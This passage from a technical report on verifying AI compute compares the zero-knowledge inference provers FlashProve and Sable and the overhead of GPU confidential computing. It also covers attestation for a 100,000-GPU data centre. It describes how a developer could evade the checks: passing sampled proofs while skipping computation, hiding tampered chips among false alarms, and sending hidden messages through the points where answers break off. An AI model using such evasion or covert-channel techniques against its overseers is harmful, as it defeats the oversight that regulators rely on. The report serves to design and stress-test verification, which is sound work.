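According to Solberg, commitments, lookups and the equations' terms account for nearly all of the proving time. That time grows quickly with the length of the text, because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and every comparison needs a lookup. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens.

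### Two provers on large models

FlashProve and Sable both came out in November 2026 and use similar mathematics for somewhat different jobs. The table gives their main results and the conditions for each. Anthropic measured the figures for FlashProve, and Solberg measured those for Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 4-bit weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, 8-bit weights |
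| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Reply tokens checked | One by default | All |
| Speed, counting prompt tokens | About 110 tokens per second | 41 to 65 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 135 to 346 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one | 19 to 40 s on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

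FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second comes from processing 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together in about 223 seconds, and most of those tokens can belong to the prompts. By default, each proof certifies only the next token after the text. The system can also check every token of a stored reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers found no measurable difference in speed. But Solberg points out that this option accepts tokens under a looser rule than requiring each one to be the model's first choice.

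The overhead figures also have different baselines. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead per GPU is about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with vLLM running the same model in an 8-bit floating-point format on eight H100s. Ticong explains that this comparison covers the time to process prompts, so it isn't the overhead relative to running a whole service.

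Solberg reports that proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B in his own program. Compared with a well-tuned 8-bit floating-point service, the factor rises to about 90 for a 4,096-token request. Proving Qwen3-32B, which has more attention to prove, took 50 to 68 times as long as running it. The factor was only 17 to 21 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, mainly because Solberg's program generates text slowly with that model. The 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B cost 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

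Even so, both are large improvements. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but has not published its code.

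A developer with secret weights couldn't use the current version of Sable. Each proof reveals some of the stretched weight data, and the developer uses the same commitment for every proof, so someone who collected about 19,000 proofs would have half of the data, enough to calculate every weight. Solberg therefore recommends this version for open models, whose weights are already public, and plans to add a zero-knowledge layer. The proof can also reveal parts of the prompts to whoever checks it, so a developer shouldn't combine different customers' requests in one proof.

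FlashProve masks the weights with random values, which limits how many requests each commitment can cover. A commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers around 16 million requests, after which the developer has to prepare another. Infobae notes that the model's architecture remains visible, and that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

### The customer has to receive the integer model

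Both systems prove what an integer version of a model does, which isn't quite the same model as the usual floating-point version. The integer version has a single correct output to prove, which the floating-point version lacks because of the rounding differences that also affect re-runs.

Solberg measured the difference by having both versions predict text from Wikipedia. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, while that of an 8-bit floating-point version was only 0.7% higher. About a third of the gap came from storing two of the quantities used in attention with 8 bits. Storing them with more bits would remove that third but add an estimated 30% to 68% to the proving time.

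Scores on ordinary tests changed less for two other models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their integer versions stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For FlashProve, the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Anthropic ran no task benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much a customer would notice.

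Even differences this small prevent a developer from serving the floating-point model and proving the integer one afterwards, because the two versions' outputs are likely to differ somewhere over a whole reply. Anthropic's team scored 192 stored replies from an ordinary floating-point service, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position, according to Ticong. All 192 would have failed the strict check, although nobody had substituted a model.

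FlashProve's looser rule would accept some of them, since it allows a limited number of departures from the first choice. This makes the proof weaker, because it shows only that the text meets the rule's limits under the integer model. A reply from a closely related model might meet them too.

It is safer to serve the integer model to everyone. The regulator should then also run its biological-weapons test on that version, just as it shouldn't accept a test of a rounded model when customers use the full one. Serving the integer model isn't necessarily slow. Solberg's program generated text about as fast as an 8-bit floating-point service when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests together, it generated text at 79% of the service's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

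Song (2026) tries to avoid the integer model in *FlashProve-Next*, which, despite its name, is a separate project by an independent researcher. The developer serves its normal floating-point model and saves values from the computation as it runs. Afterwards, the developer commits to those values and proves a random selection of small blocks. The proof recalculates each selected block from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if the difference is no larger than rounding could cause. Because every block starts from recorded inputs, rounding differences don't build up over the whole model. In tests on five models, this tolerance never rejected an honest result in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations.

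Checking only some blocks brings back the weakness of sampling. At the default settings, a developer can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Even detecting cheating on half the blocks takes many samples, because the developer derives the selection from a hash of its own commitment and can keep trying new commitments until the selection is favourable. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half the blocks are false, 105 samples all miss them with probability 2^−105, so even after 2^64 attempts the chance of success is only about 2^−41. The proof draws 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. Reducing the tolerance from a half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much computation to prove.

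These settings suit a customer who suspects a company of routing requests to a cheaper model, since that makes nearly every block false. They suit a treaty less well. Song describes an attack in which the developer sets part of the recorded computation to zero, so that later blocks are trivially consistent. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the prompt processing in an 80-layer model, but leaves the attack out of scope as exotic because it would serve only to fool the proof system. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have good reason to try such an attack. The system's main demonstration also used a model far smaller than today's large ones, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It took 450 seconds of GPU time with a smaller set of 153 samples.

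*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up more certainty for speed. The developer commits to all the activations in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only those along a path through the network. In the paper's measurements, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method relies on "separability assumptions" about neural networks, while zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions. A regulator would have to judge how well the separability assumptions hold against a developer trying to break them.

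### Proving one reply in 10,000

A developer could greatly reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of its replies. If a proof costs 72 times as much as the work it covers, proving one reply in 10,000 adds about 0.7% (72/10,000). At 94 times, it adds 0.9%. These percentages are relative to FlashProve's baseline, the cost of processing prompts. Generating text usually takes more GPU time than processing the same amount of prompt text, so the proofs would probably add a smaller percentage to the total serving cost.

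As with re-runs, the developer has to commit to its replies before the regulator draws the sample. The procedure could go as follows:

1. The developer answers its customers as usual and saves the prompts and replies.
2. Every hour, it puts hashes of them into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. The regulator then draws a random sample from the tree.
4. The developer proves the chosen replies.

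The developer might put corrected replies into the tree instead of the ones it sent. To catch this, each customer could ask for a Merkle proof that the reply it received is in the tree.

By the same formula as for re-runs, the regulator needs about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 0.1% of its replies. At FlashProve's speeds, 3,000 proofs of 1,024-token texts would take about eight GPU-hours to produce and 17.5 hours to check on one processor thread, and would fill about 56 GB. On a large service, 3,000 replies could be far fewer than one in 10,000.

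Proving a fixed fraction of requests can even be a disadvantage. A service with 17 billion requests a day, the size in Cankaya's example, would produce 1.7 million proofs a day if it proved one request in 10,000. At that rate, FlashProve's commitment to the weights would last a little over nine days, and Sable's proofs would reveal the weights in about 16 minutes if one party collected them all.

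Even with sampling, every customer has to receive the integer model, with any loss of quality that brings, because the regulator may choose any reply to check. Sampling also can't stop harm as it happens, because FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply has gone out. A customer may already have acted on an altered answer when the check fails, as Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out.

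In a post quoted by PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic writes that such proofs could also help to verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop AI. A proof of inference could contribute by showing that a data centre produced its answers with the approved model it claims to be serving, but it couldn't show that the data centre did nothing else.

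### What a valid proof leaves unchecked

Each system leaves different parts of the service unchecked. FlashProve doesn't check how a model picks at random among likely tokens, which is how most chat services generate text. Its proof also can't distinguish a reply that the developer cut short from one that was complete. Sable covers both gaps by taking the random seed partly from a number the customer supplies and by checking that the reply ended where the rules require. But its proof covers only the integer model, so the customer has to check separately how closely that model matches the original.

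Neither proof is of much use unless the customer knows which model the commitment belongs to. A developer could commit to a cheap model under an expensive model's name and still produce a valid proof for every answer. If the model is open, anyone can download the weights and recompute Sable's commitment. If it is secret, the customer needs someone else to confirm which model was committed to, such as the regulator that holds the biological-weapons test result for the same commitment.

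The prompt needs similar care because companies often add hidden instructions before a customer's question, and these can change the answer completely. Solberg requires the customer to receive the full sequence of tokens, including any hidden instructions. FlashProve-Next would keep the instructions secret but commit to them, so the company couldn't change them unnoticed.

Proofs are also harder to use than TEEs for tests with secret questions. A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's data from the regulator, but the developer needs the questions in readable form to produce the proof. The developer can't retrain a model it has already committed to, but it could use the questions to prepare the next one.

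The largest gap is that a developer can produce a valid proof on any computer, at any time. Song states that the proof shows that the developer has a correct record of the computation, but not which GPU carried it out. A regulator that checks a million proofs therefore cannot tell from them what the developer's other chips were doing, or what the chips that ran the proven computations did for the rest of the day. Attested hardware and network taps at least collect evidence at a particular machine.

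A proof also replaces some trust in the chip with trust in software and mathematics. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, to prove the main security properties of FlashProve's protocol. They also wrote a slow proof-checking program in Lean, which agreed with the faster C++ version in every test. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the written description, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and a person still has to compare them. Two rival states could each write their own checking program, which is much easier than each making its own GPU. Because FlashProve and Sable rely on hashes, they should be less vulnerable to quantum computers than zkLLM, which uses elliptic curves.

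### Proofs about training

Proofs of a finished model's answers can't settle a developer's claim about its training compute. Xia and colleagues list several proof systems for training, with results reported by each system's own developers. The term "proof of training" refers to quite different claims.

| System | Claim that the proof supports | Claim that it leaves open | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
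| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step used the committed data and weights | How the developer made the original model | 122 to 249 s per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters |
| VFT | The same, with the steps combined into one certificate | How the developer made the original model | 17 to 31 s per step on two to four GPUs |
| VeriDP | Each step limited the influence of single examples and added noise, to protect privacy | Whether the data were acceptable | 0.3 to 8.5 s per example for models of up to 11 million parameters |
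| zkLLMPoT | A finished model reaches the claimed score on inputs that an auditor picked | The data and compute behind the model | 41 to 131 s per 512-token input for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters |

VeriLoRA and VFT prove low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. One commitment to the original weights therefore covers every step. Even so, proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof processes about 2.9 TB of data, and it fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

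These proofs would be useful for a rule about fine-tuning. A developer could show that it turned a tested model into a customer's version using only the declared data, which would link two certificates when the weights change between them. The proofs don't help verify the claim that the original training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

zkLLMPoT avoids the training steps and examines the result. Its cost doesn't depend on how long the training took, which makes it affordable for large runs, although the reported times cover only some of the model's operations. The proof could support a claim about a test score. A developer that trained the model on undeclared chips, or copied the weights from someone else, could pass the same audit.

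To prove the compute claim, the developer would need proofs that lead from random starting weights to the finished model. Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer uses an extra 5% of compute for verification. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, that is enough for 50 proofs. Checking 50 random steps would have a 95% chance of catching a false record only if at least about 6% of the steps were false. With the same compute, the developer could have 50,000 random steps re-run on a trusted cluster, which would give a 95% chance of detection even if only about 0.006% of the run's steps were false.

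The factor of 1,000 is probably too low for full training, because all the weights change at every step and the developer can't reuse one commitment. Existing systems also need whole numbers or something close to them, while developers train their largest models in floating point. Switching to exact arithmetic might change how well the model learns. Checking floating-point steps within a tolerance, as FlashProve-Next does for answers, would again allow many small errors to add up.

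## How much does confidential computing slow AI work?

Confidential computing adds much less work than a mathematical proof. In tests, NVIDIA's confidential mode reduced a machine's output by between less than 1% and just over 50%, depending mostly on the software and the type of job. With the newest proof systems, proving an answer takes roughly 20 to 90 times as much work as producing it. Earlier systems took thousands of times as much, according to Jin and colleagues.

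Published figures are hard to compare because researchers calculate them in different ways. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that an H100 running Mistral-7B produced 1,459 tokens per second normally and 1,239 in confidential mode. The paper gives the gap as 17.7% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. As a share of normal output, which is more useful for planning, the loss is 15.0%.

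### Answering requests on one GPU

Early tests found small slowdowns. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and long texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* found similar slowdowns on an H100 GPU, and slowdowns of about 4–5% on CPUs with Intel's SGX and 5–10% on CPUs with Intel's TDX. The CPUs were much slower than the GPU even without confidential computing, but cheaper to rent. With Llama 2 7B and texts of 128 tokens, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPUs for small batches, and the costs were equal at a batch size of 128.

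Some losses in more recent tests are much larger. Tinfoil, the private AI company, published results for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in Verma and Drean (2026), *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* The table compares these results with other single-GPU tests.

| Test | GPU | Model | Requests and text length | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 NVL | Llama 2 7B | Increasing batch sizes and input lengths | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% |
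| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second, lengths not given | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second, lengths not given | 17.5% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Gemma 4 31B | 8 at once, 128 tokens in and 128 out | 22.0% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Gemma 4 31B | 8 at once, 8,192 tokens in and 512 out | 11.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 to 64 at once, lengths not given | 34–39% |
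| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 to 32 at once, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |

The last two rows show results from the same type of chip. The models differ, but most of the gap between the two results is due to changes in the software that runs them.

### Launches and transfers cause most of the loss

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and measured 99.8% of the normal speed. The slowdown occurs when commands or data travel between the CPU and GPU, because they have to pass through encrypted channels.

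For each token of an answer, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands that launch small programs. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They estimate that vLLM makes about 185 launches per step with Qwen3.5-9B. With eight requests at once, the extra time accounts for the loss they measured:

```
extra time:          185 launches × 12.3 µs  ≈  2.3 ms per step
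normal step:         4.5 ms
confidential step:   6.8 ms
output lost:         2.3 / 6.8  ≈  34%
```

The extra time hardly depends on how much arithmetic each launch starts. If the normal step took 45 ms, the same 2.3 ms would reduce output by about 5%. Steps take longer when a model does more arithmetic per token, the GPU handles more requests together, or the requests contain more text. Large models with long requests therefore tend to lose less. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

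A model's total size doesn't always predict its slowdown, though. In Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-30B-A3B slowed down more than the smaller Mistral-7B. This may be because the Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so each launch may start less arithmetic. The explanation is uncertain because Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went and tested the models at different request rates.

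In the same study, the Qwen model reached its limit sooner in confidential mode. Its output levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 1.01 per second with 40 in normal mode. A company that tested confidential mode only under light load might therefore buy too few GPUs.

Software can avoid much of the launch overhead by recording a sequence of launches, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that made 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one. vLLM already uses graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer, which leaves many separate launches.

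Copying the chosen token back to the CPU causes another delay. Normally this happens in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish while the GPU sits idle. This is the main cause of the 34–39% loss for Qwen3-8B. Adapted software moves the copy to a separate thread so that the CPU can keep preparing work. Yin and Wang recovered up to 92% of the lost speed this way on a B300, although they didn't repeat that test. Turning off vLLM's background scheduling instead recovered 57%.

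Confidential mode also slows large transfers. Yin and Wang measured 55 GB per second from the CPU to a B300 normally and 11 GB per second in confidential mode. This makes little difference while a model stays in the GPU's memory, but it matters for a service that keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested such a service on an H100 and found that confidential mode reduced its throughput by 31–41%. Better software can help here too. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 to 8.4 seconds by opening several secure channels at once.

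Performance is harder to measure in confidential mode, which restricts precise timers because they could leak information about the protected work. Programs that time several versions of a calculation to pick the fastest may therefore pick a slow one. Leftover activity from earlier jobs can also distort the results. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% performance loss on a job that lost only 2% after they restarted the machine.

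### When eight GPUs share the work

GPUs that run a model together have to exchange results after each layer, so confidential computing usually slows a model more when it is split across more GPUs. Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6 with vLLM. For a single request, confidential computing reduced throughput by 54% on eight B300s and 41% on four. With 128 requests at once, the reductions were 32% and 27%.

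Adapted software again performed much better. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s. With 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, the loss was about 3%. The loss was half that on four GPUs, which produced 94% as much output as eight. But when replies were only 256 tokens long, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. Reading the prompt involves large exchanges of data between the GPUs, and these take up a larger share of the total time when the reply is short.

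NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims that confidential computing maintains 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on an HGX B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, using inputs of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,024 tokens. Performance fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of about 4%. Only two of the 14 settings achieved 98%. The tests used adapted software, so a company with standard software may lose more performance.

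### Training and the encrypted exchange of gradients

In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. The GPUs must then combine their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of encrypting these exchanges.

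By default, the GPUs pass pieces of their gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 steps to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. At each step, a GPU encrypts one piece and creates a tag for it, then decrypts another piece and checks its tag. PyTorch, the training software, also starts exchanging gradients before it has calculated all of them, which divides them among many separate exchanges. GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 exchanges per training step:

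```
operations per exchange:       4 × (n − 1)  =  4 × 3     =  12
operations per training step:  142 exchanges × 12        =  1,704
```

On four GPUs, training steps took an average of 8.68 times as long with confidential computing as without it, across six models. GPT-2 XL was 41.6 times slower, partly because each GPU had only enough memory to process one example at a time, which left little arithmetic to offset the time spent exchanging gradients. Lee and colleagues then reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times by combining the gradients into larger packets.

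NVIDIA hadn't released suitable drivers, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. Their results therefore don't measure the speed of NVIDIA's own multi-GPU mode, and they compared their programs with NVIDIA's actual confidential mode on only one H100. Blackwell, unlike Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic. Someone replying in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* claims that Blackwell's encryption circuits work at nearly the full speed of the link.

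Two companies that sell confidential computing have since tested training on NVIDIA's actual multi-GPU modes. Neither reports the batch sizes or sequence lengths it used.

| Test | Hardware | Training run | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model, 8-bit | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% |
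| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, low-rank | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, low-rank | 32% |

Confidential computing noticeably reduces the throughput of NVIDIA's hardware, but the slowdown is not several-fold. Low-rank fine-tuning slows more than full fine-tuning because it involves less arithmetic but nearly as many kernel launches and data transfers.

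Asad and Grunseid attribute their training slowdowns entirely to encrypted communication. The H200 results suggest that something else also contributes, because those GPUs slowed about as much without encrypting their links. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. They think the delay comes from setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware, so faster encryption circuits might not remove it.

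Encryption matters more for large transfers. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed direct transfers between B200s by 11–18%. The usual operation for combining gradients slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, or about 16%, although the paper gives the drop as 10%. Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the switches between GPUs from adding up gradients as they pass through, because the switches can't read encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions.

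### Results from eight GPUs may not apply to a whole data centre

None of these tests involved training a model on more than eight GPUs. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, and the connections between them are much harder to protect without losing speed. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this on their B200 system, so data must pass through the CPUs of both the sending and the receiving machine. They didn't measure the effect.

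*Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of about 3 GB per second between confidential machines with one H100 each, compared with 40 GB per second normally. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB in a 16-bit format. Sending them once over one such connection would take 3.5 seconds normally and 47 seconds in confidential mode. A real training run would divide the gradients among many connections and send some during other calculations, so its total slowdown would be different. A test inside one server doesn't include this delay.

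Traffic between servers also needs its own encryption. NVIDIA's design for confidential data centres leaves this to the applications. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common way to encrypt network traffic.

Other effects of scale could raise or lower the percentage loss. Large batches and models give each GPU more arithmetic per launch, which should reduce it. But a ring needs more steps as it grows, and one delayed machine can hold up all the others. Large clusters can use other patterns, such as a tree, but in Lee and colleagues' emulation the tree took 1.81 times as long as the ring. Confidential computing adds almost no time to arithmetic, and this should hold on a large cluster because it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. The slowdown in communication can't be extrapolated in the same way, so the loss on a frontier run could be above or below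 the 10–20% seen on eight GPUs.

New hardware may reduce the uncertainty. The planned direct encrypted access to a virtual machine's memory is based on a standard called TDISP and could cover network cards as well as GPUs. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin's performance is "comparable to unencrypted models", but gives no figures with the claim. For the previous generation's 72-GPU racks, NVIDIA announced support for a different design, Confidential Bare Metal, only in October 2026, according to the vendor Super Protocol (2026). In that design, the customer has to secure the entire operating system, so results from virtual machines may not apply.

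Regulators might also want more than today's confidential mode provides. One proposal is to add a separate processor that inspects everything entering or leaving an AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the effect on performance as an open engineering question.

### The cost on 100,000 chips

If confidential mode reduces the output of a developer's 100,000 chips by 5%, the developer loses the output of 5,000 chips. Those chips would cost $150 million at $30,000 each, roughly the price *Confidential LLM Inference* gives for an H100 NVL. The figure would be $30 million for a 1% loss and $900 million for a 30% loss.

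Restoring the original output takes a slightly larger percentage increase in chips than the percentage of output lost, because the added chips also run more slowly. The table gives the number of extra chips needed and how long a 90-day training run would take without them. A 12% loss corresponds to the 16-bit training run on eight B200s.

| Output lost | Equivalent number of chips | Extra chips needed | Length of a 90-day run |
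|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,010 | 91 days |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5,263 | 95 days |
| 12% | 12,000 | 13,636 | 102 days |
| 30% | 30,000 | 42,857 | 129 days |

A slowdown can also raise the electricity used per answer, even though GPUs draw less power when idle. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests, GPU power fell from 687 to 543 watts while output fell by 39%, so the GPU used about 29% more energy per token.

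How long hashing takes depends on what the developer commits to. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, hashing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 29 seconds, or roughly 0.55 GB per second if the weights were in a 16-bit format. If a developer saved a trillion-parameter model, about 2 TB in that format, once an hour, one machine would take about an hour to hash each save. But 1,000 machines could each hash a part and combine the results in a Merkle tree in under four seconds. Even if all training stopped during that time, the developer would lose 0.1% of its output, or as much as 100 chips produce. Saving and hashing the optimizer state too could make the loss several times larger.

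More detailed records slow training much more. When Jin and colleagues recorded the values at the edges of each block, training Qwen2.5-14B took 19% longer. That includes the time spent copying, storing and hashing the data. With the same overhead, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose the output of about 16,000, more than the 12,000 lost to confidential computing at the B200 training rate.

Workload certificates add overhead from both confidential computing and hashing, while recomputation adds overhead from hashing and re-runs. Re-running 300 of 10,000 equal segments would take another 3% of the original computation, which also assumes that the trusted machines run as efficiently as the developer's own.

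## What does it take to equip a whole data centre?

Suppose the developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days. With eight GPUs to a server, it needs 12,500 servers. If each server also has two CPUs, four NVLink switches and a network card for every GPU, the regulator has about 275,000 devices to account for, not counting the switches that connect the servers. The regulator's evidence has to remain valid throughout the run as some of these devices fail, their makers release new firmware, and the developer's engineers change the training code.

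### Attesting 12,500 servers as one system

A single server can already combine its GPUs' reports with its own. But 12,500 valid reports don't show that the servers form the cluster the developer declared. The developer could connect another 500 servers and leave them off the list, and every report the regulator received would still pass. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore calls for "verifiable cluster configuration", meaning evidence of which devices a cluster contains and how its owner has set it up.

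The developer could provide this by committing, before training begins, to a list of every device and its place in the network. Each server would attest when it starts, then exchange encryption keys only with servers on the list. NVIDIA's reference design leaves the connections between applications unprotected, so unless the keys are tied to the attestation reports, an approved program could be exchanging gradients with an unlisted machine.

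The amount of data is manageable. Even if each report and its certificates took up 10 kilobytes, daily reports from all 275,000 devices would total under 3 GB, and the developer could commit to each day's reports with one Merkle root.

The variety of devices is a bigger problem. The lack of a common attestation format already complicates checks on CPUs and GPUs, and servers also contain parts from many other suppliers, as Ruiloba Portilla notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025). Some of these parts may be unable to sign a report. Data centres can use services that gather measurements from thousands of servers, but these let the operator enforce its own security policies. A regulator that saw only the operator's summary would have to trust the developer, so it needs the signed reports too.

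### A hundred false alarms a day

If 0.1% of 100,000 GPUs wrongly fail attestation each day, there will be 100 false alarms a day. A GPU might wrongly fail because a message arrived late or the list of accepted firmware was out of date. The chance that all the GPUs pass on the same day is about 1 in 10^43, so requiring every GPU to pass for the run to continue would stop it every day.

Stopping the run for each alarm would be nearly as bad. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Cankaya and colleagues use this to estimate one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have 48 failures a day, and adding 100 false alarms a day would roughly triple the number of interruptions.

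A better procedure is to keep the run going and remove only the flagged server. If each alarm took a server out of use for four hours, the average loss would be 133 GPUs, or 0.13% of the cluster. The developer would need spare servers to take over and staff to handle the alarms. At half an hour per alarm, 100 alarms a day would take 50 hours of work.

Repeating a failed check before anyone investigates would reduce the work. When the regulator sends a new challenge, a chip that failed because of a late message should pass, while one with altered firmware should fail again. If this removed nine in ten false alarms, a person would need to look at the remaining ten a day.

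The developer might try to hide tampering among the false alarms. If it altered 1,000 chips and let them fail gradually over the 90 days, the regulator would see about 11 extra alarms a day. The daily number would normally vary by about 10 either way, so no single day would look suspicious. But over the 90 days, the regulator would expect about 9,000 alarms, give or take 100, and would see 10,000. The regulator can detect the tampering this way only if it knows the normal rate and counts every first failure, including those that disappear on a second try. A firmware update could change the rate, and the regulator would then have to measure it again.

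### Replacing a chip in the middle of a run

When a GPU fails permanently, its replacement has a different fused key and certificate. The developer has to add the new chip to the committed list, attest it and give it the keys for the run. The developer also has to record what happened to the old chip, because a developer could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere. If each of the 48 daily failures led to a replacement, the list would change more than 4,000 times in 90 days.

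After a failure, training usually resumes from the last checkpoint, and the chips repeat the steps since then. The training transcript must include the abandoned steps. They don't contribute to the final weights, but they used computing time that the regulator will want to account for. Otherwise, the developer could use the chips for something else and blame the missing hours on failures.

A developer serving a model to customers can also use failures to send hidden messages. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it breaks off can carry about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs with a normal failure rate could send about a kilobit a day this way, which is far too little to send a model's weights. A sudden rise in broken answers would be a reason to investigate.

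### Firmware updates, new code and debugging

New firmware has a new measurement, which the regulator has to accept before the developer installs the firmware. On an H100, a firmware update also changes the attestation key, so every updated chip needs a new certificate. The developer would probably avoid updating 12,500 servers during a run. At 500 servers a day, the update would take 25 days, and the regulator would have to accept both versions in the meantime.

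A security flaw in the firmware makes updates harder to time. If the regulator immediately removes the flawed version from its list, all 100,000 GPUs fail verification at once and training stops. If it allows a month for the update, the developer has a month to exploit a known flaw. The regulator and the developer should agree on deadlines beforehand, with shorter ones for more serious flaws. They also need a way to prevent the developer from reinstalling the old version after the update.

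Training code changes much more often than firmware. Ruiloba Portilla describes three ways to approve verification code, which also apply to training code. An independent auditor can read the code, but this is slow. Several of the company's own reviewers can sign it, but then outsiders have to trust the company. Or a program in a TEE, possibly an AI agent, can review the code without revealing it. This could keep up with daily changes, but the approval would only be as reliable as the program's ability to find deliberate tricks.

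One way to reduce the work is to split the software in two. A small program that starts jobs, hashes files and keeps the log would change rarely, and the regulator would approve each new version. The training code could change at any time, but the small program would record the code's hash and keep a copy for later inspection. This would let engineers work at their usual speed. However, the regulator could no longer stop bad training code before it ran, and would have to make sure that the code couldn't interfere with the log.

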